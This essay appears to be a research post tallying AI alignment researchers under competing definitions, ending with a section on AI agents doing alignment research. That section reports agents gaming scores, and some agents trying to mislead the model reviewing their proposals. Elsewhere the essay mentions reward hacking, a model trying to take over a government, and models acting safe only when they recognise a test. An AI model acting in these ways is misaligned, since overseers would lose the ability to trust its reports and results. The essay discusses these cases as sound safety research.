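- **Alignment of the earliest superintelligences** might be much easier. It could be enough if those systems have time to work out how to align their successors.

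Joe Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem* makes a similar distinction. In its account, people could solve the whole problem without being confident that the solution would work for an AI as intelligent as physics allows.

The list doesn't fit either goal well. If the goal is indefinite scalability, debate should be removed from the list. If the goal is to align the earliest superintelligences, debate can stay, but much of the oversight and generalisation research at AI companies belongs on the list about as much. The new title doesn't resolve this, since both goals concern superintelligence.

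The same commenter pointed out that ARC wants models to follow their specification, whatever else they may want. A model that wanted to make paperclips but would never act on that desire would be fine. It isn't obvious that such a model is aligned on a strict reading of Christiano's 2018 definition, which concerns what an AI is trying to do. Even the first entry's place on the list may therefore depend on which definition the reader uses.

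One proposal was to keep "alignment" for research with a plan to solve the problem and call research meant to help such plans "meta-alignment". Its author's example was Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which develops techniques it expects to be useful for alignment but has no concrete plan for solving it. The label would also cover most of the work at Redwood Research, Truthful AI and Anthropic. The author worried that some of these researchers were studying what was easiest to study rather than what was most needed, but thought there were reasonable arguments that their work could eventually lead to alignment research in the narrower sense. On this account the field had quietly moved from alignment to meta-alignment, but it was not nearly empty.

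The term "meta-alignment" is useful because it doesn't imply that the excluded work is worthless. But it wouldn't settle the headcount, because some organisations do both kinds of work. Resolution, for example, is trying to understand deep learning, which looks like meta-alignment, and also works on guarantees, which looks like alignment. Christiano would put most of the field's effort into scientific understanding, much of which would also count as meta-alignment under the proposal.

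Commenters also named missing groups. People from CORAL, Geodesic Research and AE Studio wrote that they worked on alignment. Geodesic looks for the best-aligned starting point for a model before reinforcement learning begins. AE Studio wants approaches that would keep working as an AI improves itself and would make AI more capable rather than less. Others suggested Softmax, the researcher Owain Evans's group, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and teams inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Rob Bensinger said the institute still had a very small alignment team, although McAleese had recorded its technical research as ending in 2024.

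Most of these additions, such as AE Studio's 15 FTE, would barely change the total. The company teams could change it a lot, but whether to include them depends on whether production alignment counts, which people were already arguing about.

### Disputes over transfer

Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone used the same words. A commenter on *PSA* guessed that the list was based on two arguments. The first is that methods that work on current systems may reveal little about what works on a superintelligence. The second is that people who want to align current systems will be drawn to methods that depend on those systems being weak, because these are the easiest to find. The commenter found these arguments somewhat persuasive, and added that people inside AI companies probably have relevant private information but also incentives that could bias them.

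Christiano found the standard arguments for dismissing production alignment unpersuasive. The commenter who had disputed his categories was much more pessimistic. They thought that no alignment technique in use had a real chance of scaling further, and that current models behaved much as models would if developers had trained them only to be useful. Both agreed that today's models are not aligned with what people intend. But Christiano replied that developers could push existing methods much harder than they do, so present failures don't show the methods' limits.

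Others in the thread argued about whether alignment needs theory. One commenter thought theoretical work was in a slump because companies had reached human-level AI by trial and error, without a general theory of intelligence, and expected alignment to develop the same way. Christiano answered that many theorists had long believed that large language models could scale to AGI. In 2016 he had written that a large neural network trained partly by reinforcement learning might reach human level. ARC intends to apply its methods to language models, so he saw no conflict between its theory and the way AI has developed.

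Some commenters then cited technologies that came before the theory explaining them, such as steam engines, which preceded thermodynamics by about a century, and canning, which preceded germ theory by about 50 years. Others offered general relativity and stealth aircraft as cases where theory came first. One commenter proposed comparing the roles of theory and experiment by asking whether people could still have built a technology if experiments had been arbitrarily expensive, then asking the same about theory. By this test, the atomic bomb and the stealth aircraft might have been possible with few experiments, at 10 to 100 times the cost, but not without theory.

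The inventor of canning succeeded without germ theory because he could try again when food spoiled. Another commenter observed that the theory would have helped him get it right the first time, by suggesting that he boil the can. Getting it right the first time is what matters if Yudkowsky is right that alignment has to work on the first critical try. One person argued that experiments on a superintelligence would mean building "the thing that kills us", so even theory that probably won't work is a better choice. Someone replied that experiments on weaker systems might still help, and that people can delay superintelligence for only so long.

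The historical examples can't settle this, because engineers could usually learn from their failures. With AI, that depends on whether the failures of weaker systems are similar enough to those of stronger ones to teach people what they need to know. Christiano thinks they are similar. He sees no conceptual difference between a model that tries to get reward by hacking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a smarter model that would try to take over the US government.

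But he argues that this similarity is a reason to start theoretical work now. If stronger systems will fail in a familiar way, waiting to see how current methods break down probably won't give researchers many ideas for replacing them.

### Disputes over plans

Nguyen and Barnett also mentioned people who align current or next-generation models so that these can help align later ones. People who expect researchers to need a method for superintelligence before it arrives will see this work as indirect, but it may be the most direct work available to those who plan for each generation of AI to help align its successor. Under that plan, today's methods only have to work on the next system, so they need to transfer much less at each step.

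The risk of failure still accumulates with each step. Suppose five generations separate current models from superintelligence, and each has an independent 95% chance of aligning the next. The chance that all five succeed is 77%. If each has only an 80% chance, the overall chance falls to 33%. A person could therefore be optimistic about the next model and still think the whole plan will probably fail.

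The listed groups, like the others, want to use AI to do alignment research. Resolution expects most of its impact to come from automation and wants to raise $100 million to $150 million initially, partly to pay for it. ARC is hiring someone to lead its own automation work. The listed groups differ from people who would leave the problem to future AI mainly in wanting to work out more of it beforehand.

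Resolution thinks theory makes automated research easier to trust, because attempting a proof may reveal mistakes that an experiment doesn't. It also thinks safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical. But it says people at those companies are best placed to tackle some alignment problems, and it is not confident that its own automation will work in time.

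Christiano expects AI to help too, but he doubts that anyone should rely on it to find a new approach after existing methods have failed. By then, immediate threats would take up much of people's attention, and AI might still produce conceptual research that only looks good. People might struggle to understand and trust even correct answers quickly. He wants researchers to do more of the thinking in advance. He still counts people who improve current methods as working on the problem, because he thinks those methods will more likely than not last until AI is broadly superhuman.

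## One list of researchers counted under each rule

The published figures range from three people to a few thousand, but they come from different years and cover different groups. Applying every rule to a single list of researchers removes both differences, so any variation in the counts comes from the rules.

The careers charity 80,000 Hours has published a narrower estimate alongside its figure of a few thousand people. Its *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number working on AI alignment and control at probably around 1,000, and the number working on many other AI risks in the tens. The last column of the table gives the belief about transfer that must be true for each figure to measure how much useful work people are doing.

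| Source | Date | Number | Counts | Leaves out | Belief about transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leech | 2020 | At least the same order of magnitude as the dedicated field | Academic work that helps, whatever its motive | Industry, other disciplines | At least some present work carries over |
| Soares | 2022 | 3–6 | People tackling the sharp left turn | Nearly all current-model work | Fixes found before the turn fail after it |
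| McAleese | 2022 | 277 technical, 86 non-technical | Full-time staff of safety groups, independent researchers | Part-time work, most academics | None |
| Hilton | 2023 | 400 | Direct work on existential risk | Trainees, indirect work | None, if readers credit indirect work elsewhere |
| Aschenbrenner | 2023, 2024 | "Nobody", then a few dozen | Experiments with a plausible path to aligning superhuman AI | Abstract theory, evaluations, reverse engineering of networks | Existing methods mostly fail, but new ones tested on present models may last |
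| Wentworth | 2024 | No figure, but a small minority | People tackling the hard problems | Most of the field | Little of today's research will still matter |
| McAleese | 2025 | 604 technical, 500 non-technical | Staff of safety groups | Most independents and academics | None |
| 80,000 Hours | 2025, 2026 | A few thousand | People working on major AI risks | Work on lesser harms | None |
| Arb Research | 2025 | 1,142–2,872, with overlaps | People on each research agenda | Most work that refines deployed models | None for the total |
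| Nguyen and Barnett, in *PSA* | 2026 | Almost nobody | Work that "unarguably" aims directly at superintelligent alignment | Evaluations, control, most current-model work | Almost nothing carries over |
| Christiano, replying to *PSA* | 2026 | A few hundred | Direct alignment work, including on present models | Policy and other safety work | Many techniques and lessons carry over |
| 80,000 Hours | Current guide | About 1,000 | Alignment and control | Other AI risks | None |

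Half of the rows count people by employer, aim or topic, so they don't depend on any particular belief about transfer. The rows for Leech and Christiano assume some transfer. Only four rows assume that most present work would be useless against a superintelligence, and Nguyen and Barnett's is one of them only if readers treat it as a measure of useful effort, which Nguyen and Barnett did not ask them to do.

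### From 604 people to a handful

McAleese's 2025 list suits a recount because it gives every organisation a size and a category. The table shows the count under six of the rules. A dagger marks each figure that depends on an assumed split.

| Category | FTE on the list | Hilton | Christiano | Aschenbrenner | *PSA* | Wentworth | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous | 190 | 160† | 95† | 19† | 10† | 0 | 0 |
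| Interpretability | 122 | 122 | 122 | 12† | 3† | 12† | 0 |
| Evaluations | 100 | 100 | 25† | 0 | 4† | 0 | 0 |
| Safety of language models | 82 | 82 | 82 | 8† | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 | 29 | 29 | 3† | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent foundations | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 4–8† |
| All other categories | 73 | 73 | 13 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 604 | 574 | 374 | 42 | 30 | 20 | 4–8 |
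| Average weight | 1 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The assumptions are:

- For Hilton, all 30 FTE at MATS and the London Initiative for AI Safety are still training.
- For Christiano, half the miscellaneous research and a quarter of the evaluations are direct alignment work, such as scalable oversight and red teaming of models' behaviour.
- For Aschenbrenner, a tenth of the work in four mostly experimental categories meets his conditions.
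- For *PSA*, a third of Google DeepMind's 30 FTE qualify, and Resolution's seven founders were on the list in 2025, four at the UK's AI Security Institute and three at Timaeus.
- For Wentworth, the tenth of interpretability that he doesn't consider bad counts in full.
- For Soares, between half and all of agent foundations addresses the sharp left turn.

No data support these fractions, and it is easy to pick ones that reproduce a published figure, so the totals should not count as confirmation of the published claims. But the pattern holds under less favourable assumptions. If *PSA* had accepted everyone at Google DeepMind, the AI Security Institute and Timaeus, its total would be 101, still only a sixth of the list. Soares would also have counted people who seriously pursue ambitious interpretability, and each 5% of that category would add 6 to his total.

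The largest total is about 150 times the smallest, although every column uses the same list of researchers. Most of the gap between Christiano's 374 and the 30 for *PSA* comes from a few decisions about whether to count whole categories of research. Interpretability accounts for 119 of the 344 people in that gap, and research on the safety of language models accounts for another 82.

### Getting into the thousands

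None of these rules can take the total above 604, because each person on the list counts at most once. Even the estimate of 1,000 people working on alignment and control must include people who are not on the list. Leaving out evaluations, security, forecasting and research on lock-in (the risk of fixing society in a bad state) reduces the list to 476. If the remaining categories had since grown by 30%, they would have about 619 FTE, so at least 380 of the 1,000 would still have to come from outside the list.

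The count reaches a few thousand only if it includes whole groups that McAleese left out of his technical list. Adding his non-technical organisations brings the total to about 1,100. Engineers who refine models after their initial training could add 500 FTE, by Arb Research's figure, and this year's research fellows could add 500 more, for a total of 2,104. The illustrative version of Leech's filter gave 832 academics before his discount, and including them would raise the total to 2,936.

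These groups overlap, and the sum mixes figures from different years, but it shows that someone can reach 3,000 without finding any new alignment organisations. If the range runs from 4 to 3,000, the highest figure is 750 times the lowest. The counting rules account for a factor of about 150, and the extra people for a factor of five. On a logarithmic scale, roughly three-quarters of the disagreement is over how to treat people McAleese had already found.

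### Working backwards from a number

Dividing a headcount by 604 gives the average weight that its author would have to put on the listed work. For 300 people it is almost exactly one half, and for 30 it is 5%. It is tempting to treat that weight as a belief about difficulty, but the effective headcount formula shows why this fails. With only two cases, the average weight is

w = (1 − P) × e + P × h,

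where P is the probability that alignment is hard, e is the average weight if it is easy, and h is the average weight if it is hard, which measures transfer. A headcount supplies w and leaves the other three quantities unknown.

Suppose first that all the listed work counts in full if alignment is easy, so e is 1. The table gives the transfer needed to produce each headcount.

| P(hard) | Transfer needed for 300 people | Transfer needed for 30 people |
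|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | No value works |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | No value works |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | No value works |
| 0.95 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Someone who reports 300 could think alignment is as likely to be hard as easy, or be certain that it is hard. Reporting 30 implies at least 95% confidence that alignment is hard only if e is 1, meaning that all of the work would help if alignment were easy. Someone who thinks only a tenth of it would help in that case gets 30 with P at 0.5 and no transfer. If they think a twentieth would help whether alignment is easy or hard, they get 30 at any value of P.

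Two people in the comparison have said enough about their beliefs to test the method. Assuming zero transfer, Christiano's count of a few hundred would suggest a 50% chance that alignment is hard enough to defeat current methods, but he puts the chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman at 20 to 30%. Aschenbrenner's count of a few dozen would suggest a chance well above 90%, yet in the same essay he was "incredibly bullish" about solving the problem. The events differ somewhat, but the method overstates pessimism in both cases because it also treats people left out for other reasons as evidence of pessimism.

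Asking people directly is better. In Katja Grace's 2023 survey of AI researchers, which 80,000 Hours cites, a majority said alignment was harder or much harder than other problems in AI, but 70% still wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

### What else could explain the low counts

Missing data is the simplest alternative explanation, and it clearly affects the higher estimates. One reader estimates that the true total is 1.5 to 2 times McAleese's 2025 figure. A commenter on *PSA* added that people who make deployed models more honest learn a good deal about scalable oversight but don't publish it. But finding these people would raise the total, so missing data can't explain why anyone would count 30 researchers rather than 604. It matters most for choosing between 600 and 1,200.

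Judgements of quality can produce very low numbers without any view of how hard alignment is. One commenter guessed that 20 of 400 researchers make half the contributions, and counting only those 20 would give a weight of 5%, the same as for *PSA*. Asking what the number would be if alignment turned out to be easy can separate objections about quality from objections about transfer. Someone who objects to transfer would raise the number sharply, while someone who thinks most of the papers are poor would barely change it. Wentworth's answer is hard to predict because he makes both complaints. Soares's is easier to predict because he included people whose research he expected to fail.

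Vocabulary explains more of the gap than either of these. The best evidence comes from 80,000 Hours, which gives both "around 1,000" and "a few thousand". These figures don't require different views of difficulty, because one covers alignment and control and the other covers all the major risks. Similarly, Nguyen and Barnett changed the title of *PSA* to specify superintelligent alignment but kept the same list. If they and Christiano all used his definition, most of the difference between 30 and 374 would disappear, even if none of them learned anything new about AI.

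Views about method explain Aschenbrenner's exclusions better than views about difficulty do, because he rejected work aimed at both the easy and the hard end of Martin's scale. Views about method also affect whether a headcount is a sensible measure. In the comments on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese compared alignment with other projects, ranging from the law of universal gravitation, which took only Newton, to the Apollo programme, which took about 400,000 people. He thought alignment was more like the Human Genome Project, which had around 3,000 researchers. Someone who expects a single theoretical insight to solve alignment will care less about whether the field has 600 people or 6,000 than about how many of them could have that insight.

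The purpose of an estimate matters too. Aschenbrenner and Soares both wanted more people to join, and a small number makes a better recruiting argument. But a wish to recruit can't be the general explanation, because 80,000 Hours, whose work is recruiting, has raised its figure tenfold since 2022. Nguyen and Barnett wanted to correct a misconception, so a strict definition was the natural choice.

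Beliefs about how hard alignment is therefore affect the estimates less than the strictest claims suggest. These beliefs explain why Soares and Wentworth think the work they exclude is unlikely to help, and why they find the small number alarming. The same beliefs explain much less about who appears on *PSA*'s list or why Christiano's estimate is no higher than a few hundred.

### Counting as an optimist

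If beliefs about alignment's difficulty determine the counts, people who expect present methods to keep improving should count nearly everyone. The computer scientist Boaz Barak comes close to this view in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026). One of the graphs, which are sketches of his intuitions, shows models becoming better aligned as they become more capable. He says this holds across several measures, including how well models comply with their written specifications.

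Barak thinks AI has already passed the point where people can reliably supervise it at scale, but that alignment has continued to improve. He attributes this partly to the absence of very significant scheming or collusion in models as of March 2026, which let developers use some models to monitor others. This puts him around level 4 or 5 of Martin's scale, where human feedback is no longer enough but assisted oversight still works. He says his view would be undermined if models became schemers, because their awareness of their situation would make it hard even to measure their alignment.

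He wants ways to turn more computing power into better honesty, monitoring and obedience to what people intend. Finding them would take many rounds of experiments, and he doesn't believe that alignment is missing only "one clever idea". By this standard, nearly all of the 604 researchers on McAleese's list are doing relevant work. An optimist could also exclude agent foundations, the Alignment Research Center and provably safe AI, but that would remove only 13 people. The optimist would also have good reason to add the 500 or more engineers who refine current models, which would bring the total to about 1,100.

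Someone who counts many alignment researchers may still think the problem is far from solved. Barak thinks alignment is improving too slowly for the rising stakes, and that models are still far from reliable enough for high-stakes uses. He and Soares could both say that the field is not doing enough, although Barak would count about a hundred times as many people in it as Soares would.

### AI agents as uncounted researchers

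None of the estimates includes AI systems, which now do some of the research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known problems to fix in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up. Once another model had approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour. It then saw the scores on three to five safety tests and could keep trying for up to 48 hours.

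The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score, with the least progress on sycophancy and the most on reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). For all ten problems, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the problems. Each researcher had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on every problem, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Starting the agents from human ideas made no clear difference.

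This was a small project by hours worked. Fifty agents running for 48 hours make 2,400 hours, or about 1.3 FTE at 1,800 working hours a year. The model use cost roughly $4 an hour, while the human researchers received $150. Anthropic's earlier *Automated alignment researchers* reported a cost of $22 an hour, including model training. At that price, matching the hours of all 604 people on McAleese's list would cost about $24 million a year. Estimates that counted agent hours the same as human hours would mostly measure spending on computing.

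A headcount used to judge neglectedness should include AI labour, because neglectedness depends on how much work gets done. It should count that labour separately and give it its own weight. 80,000 Hours expects that once AI can do a mid-level engineer's job, existing data centres could run the equivalent of millions of engineers. If 1% of one million AI workers did safety research, those 10,000 would outnumber the people on the list by more than 16 to 1.

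A pessimist has several reasons to make that weight small. The agents could improve only what a test could measure. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an earlier version of the paper, already lists as a limitation that the results may not extend to research that people find hard to supervise. The later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized". Problems that first appear in much stronger systems have no benchmark, so agents have nothing to optimise. A pessimist also learns little from a small model that stops lying on a test, since a cleverer one could recognise the test and behave well for that reason.

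The same paper contains an experiment closer to what people hope to do with future AI. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Training on that data closed 65% of the measured safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the two models scored 156 and 158 on an index of general capability, so the experiment provides little evidence about supervising a system far more capable than the supervisor.

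Agents also make fewer independent attempts than their number suggests. Of the methods they proposed for sycophancy, 98% used one basic approach, and 95% of those for power seeking used another. Soares wanted more agendas because each independent attempt improves the odds of success, but a hundred attempts with the same flaw improve those odds barely more than one does.

Bowkis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, argue that automated research could convince people that a dangerously misaligned AI is safe, even if no agent deliberately sabotages the work. According to the paper's forum version, agents share weights, training data and methods, so their mistakes tend to coincide. An assessment that treats their results as independent can therefore be wrong even if each piece of evidence is correct.

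Checking automated alignment work is already difficult. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, each of which produced a couple of hundred batches of jargon-heavy code changes. Researchers who read them often formed wrong impressions, and agents sometimes cheated blatantly to raise a score. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight, an agent tried to mislead the model reviewing its proposal. None of these attempts became a reported result.

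The case for a higher weight is that agents could also improve the tools for checking AI. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that automated experimenters could do a huge amount of work on scalable oversight, transparency and the detection of scheming. If they succeeded, their work would help at higher levels of difficulty than fixing sycophancy does. Barak expects AI to assist with alignment but not to be a "magic bullet". He doesn't think developers can wait for it, because companies keep deploying models for increasingly serious uses.

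Adding agents would therefore push the estimates further apart. Suppose agents contributed another 604 FTE, all of it on measurable failures, and this work counted fully if alignment is easy and not at all if it is hard. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that alignment is hard would add 544 to the effective headcount, and someone who thinks there is a 90% chance would add 60. Soares's count of people working on the sharp left turn would not change.
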